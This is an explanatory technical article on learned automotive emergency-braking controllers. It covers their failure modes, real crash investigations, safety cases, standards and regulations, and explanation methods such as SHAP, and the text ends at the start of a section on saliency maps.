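# Explainable AI for learned automotive braking controllers and its value as safety evidence

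## Learned braking functions and how they can fail

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes without the driver when the vehicle's software calculates that a collision is imminent. Other driver-assistance functions can also slow a car, including adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers have mostly written such functions as rules, with a set response for each kind of situation. In some newer designs, a model trained on data or on simulated driving does part of that work. A learned braking controller is such a model whose output sets or triggers the braking demand.

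Trained models are hard to inspect. An engineer can read a rule and argue about it, but a neural network consists of many numerical weights that mean nothing individually. A manufacturer must still make a safety case, a structured argument that the function is acceptably safe for its stated use. Researchers have proposed using explanation methods, which produce an account of why a model gave a particular output, as evidence for that argument. What the account must explain depends on where the model sits in the car and how braking can fail.

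### From sensor to wheel

If nothing changes, a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h, or 36 mph) will reach a stationary vehicle 20 m ahead in its lane in 1.25 seconds. Engineers call this the time to collision.

Several components must work in sequence before the car slows. Radar measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects its signal, and a camera supplies images. Detection software converts these into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary vehicle 20 m away. Combining data from the two sensors is called fusion. Decision software compares the list with the car's own path and speed and issues a brake demand, usually a deceleration in metres per second squared. The brake system turns the demand into a clamping force at each wheel, and tyre grip limits how much braking force reaches the road.

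The size of the demand follows from school physics. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so stopping within a distance d takes

a = v²/(2d)

At 16 m/s with 20 m to stop, the required deceleration is 256/40 = 6.4 m/s², about two thirds of the acceleration of gravity. However, detection, computation and the build-up of brake force take time. If together they take 0.3 s, the car covers 4.8 m without slowing, 15.2 m remain, and the required deceleration rises to 256/30.4 = 8.4 m/s². Full braking on a good dry road reaches perhaps 9.8 m/s², which would stop the car in 13.1 m, so the total delay can be at most about 0.43 s. Because the required deceleration grows with the square of speed, a car going twice as fast needs four times the deceleration to stop in the same distance.

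### Where a learned model can sit

The most familiar use of learning in braking is detection. It is very hard to write rules that pick a pedestrian out of camera pixels, and a neural network trained on labelled images does the job better. In AEB, such a network can supply the entry "pedestrian, 12 m, moving left" while the later steps stay conventional. The network does not compute a braking force, but its output triggers the braking demand in the sense that the car does not brake if the network misses the pedestrian. AEB systems on the road depend on camera detection, although carmakers seldom publish which parts they trained.

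Researchers have also trained models to make the braking decision itself. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to brake for a pedestrian who may step into the road. The network receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps. Every 0.1 s it selects one of four decelerations: 0, 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The method, a deep Q-network, estimates the sum of future rewards for each option, with distant rewards counting for less, and the controller takes the option with the highest estimate. The network learns these estimates by trial and error in a driving simulator. For the car in the example, only the highest setting would avoid a collision. Braking at 5.9 m/s² from the full 20 m, with no delay, the car would still hit the stationary vehicle at about 4.5 m/s.

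What the network learns depends on the reward, and Chae and colleagues wrote that by hand. In each time step it is

r = −(αx² + β)·Δv − (ηv² + λ)·c

where x is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, Δv the speed shed in that step, v the car's speed, and c equals 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The first term makes early braking expensive. The second makes collisions expensive, and fast ones slightly more so. With the published weights (α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01, λ = 100), shedding 1 m/s costs 0.5 points at 20 m and about 0.13 points at 5 m, while a collision at 16 m/s costs about 103. Only 2.6 of those 103 points depend on the speed of impact. Somebody chose these four numbers, and a poor balance between the two terms, as the authors point out, produces a controller that is either too conservative or reckless.

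Collisions happened so rarely in training that learning was unstable. Chae and colleagues therefore kept a separate store of past collisions, called "trauma memory", and mixed ten samples from it into every training batch. They then ran 10,000 simulated trials at each of sixteen time-to-collision values. The controller hit no crossing pedestrian at 1.5 s or above. It failed in 0.74% of trials at 1.3 s, 19% at 1.1 s, and 61% at 0.9 s. They attribute these failures to initial speeds so high that full braking could not have prevented the collision. The controller also never stopped needlessly for a pedestrian who stayed put. These results are good, but the task was narrow. The simulator supplied the pedestrian's position with only slight noise added, so the trials tested the braking decision but not the detection it depends on.

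A more recent design, from a separate group, checks the learned decision before acting on it. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) considers three vehicles in a line that exchange data by radio. The first brakes as hard as it can, the last does the same after a delay, and a learned controller sets the deceleration of the one in the middle. Full braking is not always best for the middle vehicle, because it may avoid the car in front but be hit by the one behind. Harm is defined as the square of the closing speed at impact, weighted by the vehicles' masses. The algorithm predicts the harm from the learned policy, calculates from equations the least harm that any constant deceleration would cause, and uses whichever option has less predicted harm.

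Wang and colleagues tested the check on a policy whose training they had cut short. Over 5,000 simulated episodes with gaps of 5 to 10 m, the unfinished policy alone ended in a collision 75% of the time, compared with 85% for the best constant deceleration. Its average harm was higher, however, at 12.2 compared with 9.9. Combining the two reduced collisions to 60% and harm to 7.4. A learned controller can therefore crash less often yet cause more harm, and a simple comparison catches part of that problem. The comparison is only as reliable as its equations and radio data. In one scenario, a fully trained policy made the middle vehicle speed up briefly before braking at full force, which few engineers would have written as a rule. Like the 2017 controller, this one has only run in simulation.

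Further down the chain, a model could distribute braking force among the wheels. Brake-by-wire systems allow this because an electronic signal commands the brakes, replacing the direct mechanical or hydraulic link from the pedal. One such system is Sensify, from the Italian manufacturer Brembo, which has no hydraulic circuits and controls braking at each wheel. It has entered series production for an unnamed carmaker, according to Vehicle Dynamics International's *Brembo's fluid-free Sensify system enters production for global OEM* (2026). Brembo has also claimed that Sensify uses artificial intelligence. In *Brembo's Sensify aims to revolutionize braking* (Wolfe, 2022), chief executive Daniele Schillaci says that AI gives drivers "a unique driving experience", but he does not say what the AI has learned. The version that Brembo demonstrated at the time still contained a hydraulic actuator.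 The 2026 article describes "intelligence at wheel level" and does not mention AI. Neither account specifies whether a trained model sets the brake force, estimates the grip of the road, adjusts the feel of the pedal or does something else, so they do not establish that Sensify is a learned braking controller.

A single network can also drive the whole car, turning sensor data into steering and speed commands without necessarily producing a list of objects in between. Chae and colleagues already cited research of this kind in 2017, but it is hard to establish from outside how far any car on sale works this way. In this design, braking has no separate detection and decision stages, so an engineer who wants to know whether the network registered a stationary vehicle may have no object list to check.

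### Braking too late and braking for nothing

Wherever the model is used in the braking function, the car can brake too late, or not at all, for a real obstacle. If the detector in the example needs another half second to register the stationary vehicle, the total delay grows to 0.8 s, leaving 7.2 m for braking. Even if the car then decelerates at 9.8 m/s², it hits the stationary vehicle at 10.7 m/s, two thirds of its original speed.

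The car can also brake when nothing is in its way, a failure drivers know as phantom braking. It might, for example, brake at 6.4 m/s² for the shadow of a bridge. A driver following one second behind, who can brake equally hard, would then have to react within one second to avoid hitting the car.

Reducing missed or late braking tends to increase unnecessary braking, and vice versa. A detector assigns a confidence to each object, and the designers set a threshold above which the car brakes. A distant object fills few pixels and may return an ambiguous radar signal, so confidence usually grows as the car approaches, but waiting for it uses up the distance needed to stop. A lower threshold makes the car brake earlier for real vehicles but also more often for shadows and signs. Better sensors or a better model can reduce both failures, but once the detector is fixed, changing the threshold reduces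 one only by increasing the other. This trade-off is worse when stationary vehicles are rare compared with the objects mistaken for them. For illustration, if a car passes a thousand bridges and signs for every stationary vehicle it meets in its lane, and the detector mistakes 1% of them for a vehicle, the car brakes unnecessarily ten times for each time it needs to brake.

Two crashes in early 2024 show the results of late braking at motorway speed, and how the fear of false braking contributes to it. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, provided they keep watching the road. In San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph. In Philadelphia, another struck a stationary Hyundai at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a Toyota. The two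 crashes killed three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) and found no braking by the driver or the car before either impact.

The cruise control was behaving as intended. Above 65 mph it does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars, and because unnecessary sudden braking endangers surrounding traffic. The cut-off is an extreme setting of the threshold, since above that speed the cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle however confident the detection.

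AEB had no such cut-off, but it required high confidence from camera and radar together. The Philadelphia car, which recorded more data than the other, logged that its fused sensors registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet (15 m) ahead, 0.4 s before impact. The camera had detected no threat. The NTSB's most likely explanation is that only the radar had detected the Hyundai and that the software did not treat a radar-only signal as sufficient for emergency braking. By then the car could not have stopped in time, because stopping from 71 mph within 15 m requires a deceleration of about 34 m/s², more than three times what tyres can deliver. The forward collision warning requires less confidence than AEB because a false warning does less harm than false braking, but the system requested it only in the last 0.2 s.

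Ford's representatives told the investigators that they would not expect current radar-camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at high speed. The same car model had done well in the crash-avoidance tests of its day, but those tests involved approaching a stopped car at no more than about 50 mph. The NTSB attributed the probable cause of both crashes to the drivers, one of whom was distracted and the other impaired by alcohol and probably on her phone. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause only in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it instead cited the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford's design for permitting it.

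*NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, by Skores for CNN, quotes Ford's reply that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That reply can be true even though the crashes happened, because a design limit can cause harm when nothing has broken. Safety engineers call such a limit a functional insufficiency, and they call the circumstance that brings about the harm a triggering condition. Here, the triggering condition was a stationary vehicle encountered at night and at speed. The NTSB's explanation would apply equally to a trained detector and a programmed one.

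In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into the opposite failure, after drivers of Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars reported sudden slowing on clear roads. The inquiry covered 695,000 cars. It examined cruise control and the driver-assistance functions Tesla calls Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not AEB, which NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) treats as separate. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The middle of both ranges, 15 mph in two seconds, is an average deceleration of 3.4 m/s², roughly half of what the car in the example needs. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowing. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incident reports after removing duplicates, and identified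 no collisions.

The likely cause is only partly clear. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its mid-2021 switch from combined radar and camera to camera alone. But complaints also rose around a recall, press coverage and the opening of the inquiry itself, so their number is a poor measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The regulator closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 and announced the decision on 2 July, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers as a reason and said the closure was not a finding that no safety-related defect exists.

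## What counts as safety evidence for a braking function

A manufacturer needs positive reasons to believe that a braking function is acceptably safe before selling it, whereas a regulator can close an inquiry without settling whether a car has a defect. A safety case sets out the manufacturer's reasons as claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle in its lane". Evidence is a test result, analysis, proof or record that bears on the claim. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

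For the car travelling at 16 m/s with 20 m to go, the claim breaks down into smaller ones. The detector must already have registered the stationary vehicle, no more than 0.43 s may pass before the brakes take full effect, and the brakes and tyres must deliver 9.8 m/s². Each needs its own evidence. Engineers can test the detector on labelled images, but they can establish the delay and the braking force only by measuring them on the car. The claim must also state the conditions under which it holds. On a wet road that allows only 6 m/s², the car needs 21.3 m to stop, so it hits the vehicle however quickly the software reacts. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

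An explanation of a braking decision would sit near the bottom of this tree. It might support the claim that the detector responds to the vehicle rather than the shadow beneath it, but it would not be evidence about tyre grip.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a simulated car

Carmakers seldom publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an open-source AEB function that brakes for pedestrians. The Swedish research institute RISE built SMIRK with several companies. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

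SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that falls below 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data by compressing and rebuilding it. A large error suggests that the object is unfamiliar. A few hand-written rules then check that the result makes physical sense, for instance that the pedestrian is on the ground. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full force.

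Borg and colleagues kept the operating conditions as simple as they could: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Their safety case still contained 34 items of evidence and documentation.

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" and the "only if" correspond to the two failures described earlier. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but controllable because the driver can still brake. It rated needless braking as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The first network therefore has to recognise pedestrians, and the second has to reject objects unlike anything in the training data.

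These requirements have numerical thresholds, so they can be tested. The detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, counted image by image, and miss at most 7% within 50 m. The team took the 93% figure from an example in published guidance and then checked in simulation that it was adequate. The camera supplies ten images a second, so a single miss delays detection by only a tenth of a second. But misses are not independent, because successive images are nearly identical and whatever hides a pedestrian in one will probably do so in the next. Five misses in a row are therefore more likely than the 1.7 in a million that independence would imply. For this reason, the requirements also specify that 99% of all runs of five images contain at most one miss.

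Engineers who had taken no part in developing the networks then tested them on 208,884 new images. The images came from the same simulator but showed figures that the networks had not met in training. Borg and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Limit applied | Detector alone | With the familiarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
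| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the familiarity check solved that problem but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. Over 90% of the extra misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 images. With the check, he was missed in 2,600, or 3.8% of the images that showed him. The training data contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the check probably rejected him as unfamiliar. SMIRK has no method for explaining its networks' outputs, and the published results are not enough to test that guess directly.

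For the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of runs, but the limit used in the results is 3%. The measured rate is 2.3%, so Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements holds only under the looser limit. An assessor can find this kind of discrepancy by comparing two pages of the safety case, without knowing how the network works.

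The team then tested the whole system. It chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position and speed so that every pair of settings occurred at least once, and added 13 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, but both counted as passes because the test required SMIRK to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

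One of the two collisions closely resembles the running example. The car was travelling at 16 m/s, and the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards it. SMIRK braked, but the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Even over that short distance, the impact speed should have been about 6 m/s, given the 0.3 s delay assumed earlier, full braking at 9.8 m/s² and a pedestrian running at 3 m/s. Something between the braking command and the simulated wheels seems to have delayed the braking until just before impact. The detector had recognised the pedestrian at once, so even a perfect explanation of its decision would have shown nothing wrong.

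Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulator contains only what someone has put there, so SMIRK has been exposed to very few of the things that a real camera might mistake for a pedestrian. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature. The familiarity check was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 m. The complete system detected only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road, or the stationary vehicle in the running example. SMIRK would not brake for that vehicle because the design assumes that other functions in the car handle vehicles.

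### What the standards require and what they recommend

SMIRK's safety case follows published standards and guidance, as a manufacturer's would. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A company must meet a standard's requirements to claim conformity, but the rest of the standard is advice. Most of the material on explanation in these standards and guidance documents is advice.

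ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with faults such as a broken sensor, a short circuit or a coding error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone (severity, 1 to 3), how often the car is in situations where it could occur (exposure, 1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (controllability, 1 to 3). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development and testing. The table is equivalent to adding the ratings, where a total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. For example, a fault that makes the car brake hard for no reason in dense traffic might be rated 3 + 4 + 3, which gives level D. A fault that stops automatic emergency braking from working while an attentive driver could still brake might be rated 3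 + 4 + 1, which gives level B. On these ratings, the standard sets stricter requirements for preventing needless braking than for preventing missed braking, although missed braking may cause the worse crash.

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, including harm from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. A company applying the standard identifies hazards, looks for the conditions that could trigger them, and changes the design where the risk is too high. It then tests the known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones, adding any it finds to the known list. The work ends when the company can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

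In the running example, this process would have to establish whether low sun, rain or an unusual vehicle could keep the detector from registering the obstacle in time. ISO 21448 is also generally understood to recommend analysing a model's interpretability to show that its decisions rest on relevant data. This is advice about one way to gather evidence, so a company that instead finds the dangerous conditions through road testing still achieves the purpose of the process.

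ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) searched ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and the AMLAS guidance for clauses that call for explanatory evidence, and found the most in ISO/PAS 8800. Its Annex D lists explainability as a safety-related property of an AI system, but this alone does not oblige a manufacturer to explain any particular braking decision.

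Clause 6.7.1 of the same document comes closer to requiring an explanation, though it describes causes in the system without prescribing how to find them. It defines a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or functional insufficiency, which produces an AI error that can spread through the rest of the system. In the running example, the triggering condition might be low sun, the insufficiency a shortage of backlit vehicles in the training data, and the AI error the missed vehicle. The decision software then receives no report of an obstacle, so the car does not brake. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies these errors, faults and insufficiencies.

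A manufacturer can meet that obligation in several ways. Among the available techniques, ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities as a graph, and counterfactual analysis, which examines what would have happened had something been different. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the required chain more strictly, as a demand for evidence about interventions, meaning what changes when someone deliberately alters the cause. They score explanation methods against the standards on this basis, and most of the common methods do badly. They acknowledge that they chose this reading and that other readings would favour no particular method. All of them work at NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving and so has a stake in how assessors apply the standards.

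They take only the order of the development stages from ISO 26262. The standard dates from 2018 and its methods are meant for software that engineers write and can read, so it contains no rule for explaining the output of a trained network. Engineers still have to apply it to the computer that runs the network and to the brakes that receive the network's commands.

SMIRK follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York that divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, defining the safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and testing it in the complete system. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the items that support it. SMIRK's 34 items include the requirements, three separate sets of data, test results and a log of erroneous behaviour. None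 explains individual model outputs. Borg and colleagues valued interpretability in the assessment, so they judged the detector by a single simple accuracy measure to help an assessor follow the argument. A company can therefore complete every AMLAS stage without using an explanation method, though it can add one as further evidence.

The forthcoming ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will cover AI in safety functions across industries. Its third part, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft in spring 2026, and the comment period closed on 11 April. A committee draft can change substantially, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on its wording.

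### Who accepts the evidence

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars, including the braking functions, meet federal safety standards, and they can sell them without prior approval. NHTSA can later buy cars, test them and require a recall. In May 2024 it issued the standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph, and it must brake automatically when a collision is imminent with a vehicle at up to 90 mph or a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. It must also detect pedestrians in the dark.

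FMVSS 127 would require the car in the running example, at 36 mph, to stop without touching the stationary vehicle. This is much harder at 62 mph. Full braking at 9.8 m/s² takes 39 m, and a delay of 0.3 s adds another 8 m, so the car must decide to brake almost 48 m before the obstacle. The Ford in Philadelphia registered the stationary car at less than a third of that distance. Both Ford crashes happened above 62 mph, where the standard would require automatic braking but not collision avoidance.

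The standard also has two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. These tests are sensible because both situations are known to confuse sensors, but they cover very few of the situations a car will meet in its lifetime, which also include bridges, signs and shadows. A manufacturer's car could pass both tests and still draw complaints like those from Tesla drivers.

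FMVSS 127 sets only performance requirements. Its tests apply equally to a trained network and to hand-written rules, and a manufacturer can certify a car without explaining any braking decision. Later in 2024, NHTSA revised the rule to clarify the requirements for warning signals and correct a test with an obstructed pedestrian, and it denied the industry's other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

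NHTSA has proposed delaying the compliance date in its 2024 rule by two years. The rule set the date at 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small-volume manufacturers. If NHTSA adopts the proposal, the dates will become September 2031 and September 2032. Until then the 2029 date stands. The agency announced the change on 24 November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The text describes a proposed rule, open for public comment for 60 days after its publication, although the headline says "extends". Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, also treats the delay as settled, while Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, correctly calls it a proposal.

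NHTSA bases its proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which current AEB systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, the conditions of the two Ford crashes. In the notice, quoted by Land Line, the agency fears that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would keep them off the market. It also asks for data on false braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, considers the demand to avoid every collision up to 62 mph unrealistic. It sued in January 2025 to block the 2024 rule, and Boursorama reports that the case is still pending. The dispute is about how cars perform on a test track, so a better explanation of their failures would not change whether they comply.

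In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, including the members of the European Union, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The authority appoints an organisation, called a technical service, to test the vehicle and examine the manufacturer's documents. For passenger cars, Regulation 13-H covers the brakes and Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking (AEB).

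Regulation 152 is less demanding than FMVSS 127 on the test track. It requires AEB to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². At that rate, the car in the running example would hit the stationary vehicle at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). This could be acceptable under the original 2020 version of the regulation, which allowed an impact at up to 35 km/h when a car approached a stationary one at 60 km/h and required complete avoidance only at approach speeds up to about 40 km/h.

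The UN rules, however, require more documentation than the American standard. Both regulations have an annex on the safety of electronic control systems. The manufacturer must describe what the system does, where its limits lie and how it stays safe when something fails, and must support this with an analysis of possible failures. The technical service examines the analysis and tests whether the system behaves as the documents describe. Regulation 152 also requires the manufacturer to use this assessment to show that the design avoids emergency braking when there is no risk of a collision. Regulation 13-H uses the word "explanation" for the account of the design measures that keep the system safe under fault conditions, but neither regulation requires an explanation of why a trained model produced a particular output.

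A newer UN regulation, from June 2026, covers automated driving systems, which drive the car without human supervision, while Regulation 152 still applies to AEB in ordinary cars with a driver. The new regulation makes an audited safety case central to approval, so the manufacturer must present its claims and arguments to an assessor along with its test results. If a learned controller brakes such a vehicle, the manufacturer must defend the evidence for that controller. An explanation method has a clearer role here than under a fixed test, because the manufacturer can use its results to support a specific claim and the assessor can challenge them.

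The EU's AI Act affects vehicles mostly indirectly. It requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older safety laws from most of the Act. Section B of Annex I lists these laws, which include the EU's vehicle type-approval regulation and its general vehicle safety regulation. The Act amends both regulations so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. Those rules could impose transparency duties on a learned braking controller, in whatever form the Commission gives them. The Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, but not to emergency braking.

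## What explanation methods say about a braking decision

Laws and standards use the word "transparency" for several activities. A manufacturer can document a model's structure, training data and known limits. It can trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. It can also record data while the car drives. None of these activities explains why a particular input led to a particular output. For example, the Ford's log from the Philadelphia crash showed that the camera had detected no threat, but not why the camera software had missed the stationary car.

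Researchers sometimes confuse recording with explaining. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it happen. They argue that investigators would need explanations to establish whether the car obeyed the speed limit, detected the girl, braked, and stopped afterwards. A good data recorder could answer all of these questions. An explanation method becomes useful if the recorder shows that the car did not detect her and someone asks why.

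Most explanation methods for learned controllers are post hoc, meaning engineers apply them after training the model. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes local explanations, which account for one action, from global explanations, which describe the model's overall behaviour. Understanding why the car in the running example brakes at 6.4 m/s² requires a local explanation.

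### Feature attribution and the Shapley formula

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule in 1953 to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payout.

The contribution of an input is the difference it makes to the output. A trained model usually cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP puts a reference value, the baseline, in its place. The difference also depends on which of the other inputs already have their actual values. SHAP therefore works out the difference for every combination of the others and takes a weighted average. For input i out of n inputs, the share is

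φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The factorials give equal weight to every order of switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values.

The braking formula v²/(2d) can stand in for a trained model here, because anyone can check the arithmetic. It has two inputs, the gap d and the speed v. In the decision to explain, d is 20 m and v is 16 m/s. Let the baseline be a gap of 50 m and a speed of 10 m/s. Four evaluations cover every combination:

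| Gap | Speed | Output (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m (baseline) | 10 m/s (baseline) | 1.0 |
| 20 m (actual) | 10 m/s (baseline) | 2.5 |
| 50 m (baseline) | 16 m/s (actual) | 2.56 |
| 20 m (actual) | 16 m/s (actual) | 6.4 |

With two inputs, both weights in the formula equal one half:

gap: ½(2.5 − 1.0) + ½(6.4 − 2.56) = 0.75 + 1.92 = 2.67

speed: ½(2.56 − 1.0) + ½(6.4 − 2.5) = 0.78 + 1.95 = 2.73

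The shares add up to 5.4, the difference between the actual output of 6.4 and the baseline output of 1.0. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Shapley's rule is the only one that has both this property and three others: inputs with identical effects get identical shares, an input with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their shares.

So the gap and the speed matter about equally, but only in comparison with a car doing 10 m/s with 50 m to spare. Other baselines give very different shares for the same decision:

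| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of the gap | Share of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, 10 m/s | 1.0 | 2.67 | 2.73 |
| 25 m, 5 m/s (slow traffic) | 0.5 | 0.70 | 5.20 |
| 100 m, 20 m/s (open road) | 2.0 | 6.56 | −2.16 |

Against a slow-traffic baseline, short gaps are normal, so SHAP attributes nearly all of the extra braking to the car's speed. Against an open-road baseline, the car is going slowly, so its speed reduces the braking demand and gets a negative value. All of these rows are correct, so a safety case that quotes a SHAP value has to state the baseline, and an assessor should ask why the manufacturer chose it.

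In practice the baseline is usually a collection of recorded situations, known as background data. The number of combinations is also a problem because it doubles with every added input, from 128 for seven inputs to more than a billion for thirty. A common shortcut, KernelSHAP, samples some of the combinations, fills in the absent inputs with values from the background data and runs the model on each result. It then fits a weighted linear equation to the outputs, and the equation's coefficients are the approximate shares.

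Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much background data this needs. They used a simulated moon lander and five simulated walking or swimming robots, and compared the shares from small sets of background data with those from 1,000 points. Five points were enough for a tolerable error. However, every set came from the same ten runs of the same controller, so the experiment did not test which situations the background data should cover. Recordings from a town and from a motorway would still give a braking decision different shares, as they do in the table.

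Filling in absent values can also create situations that never occur, such as a car that is 20 m from an obstacle and closing at 16 m/s, yet has five seconds to impact. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by averaging only over situations that the controller meets and that match the known inputs. But an input that the model ignores can then receive a share of the credit if it tends to change with one that the model uses.

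Beechey and Şimşek also distinguish between explaining a controller's action, the result of that action, and the controller's own estimate of the result. For the deep Q-network of Chae and colleagues, these are the braking level it chooses, whether the car then hits the pedestrian, and the future reward it estimated. SHAP values for the chosen level do not explain why the car does or does not hit the pedestrian. Engelhardt and colleagues found that the inputs that contributed most to the action were often also the ones that mattered most for overall performance. The exceptions occurred especially in tasks where a small change of action can lead to catastrophic failure, as it can in emergency braking.

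Engineers can also combine the shares from many decisions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which concerns industrial air compressors, uses SHAP at three levels: an average for each input over many situations, a plot of how an input's share varies with its value, and a breakdown of a single decision. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), to explain a whole policy, researchers usually calculate the shares for every state in one or more runs. For braking, averages over such runs can hide an input that matters only in an emergency. If an input changes the demand by 5 m/s² in one state out of a thousand and has no effect in the rest, its average share is about 0.005 m/s², even if that one state is the emergency.

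### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows attribution as a picture, with colour over the regions that influenced the output most. A list of each pixel's share would not help, because a single pixel means little.

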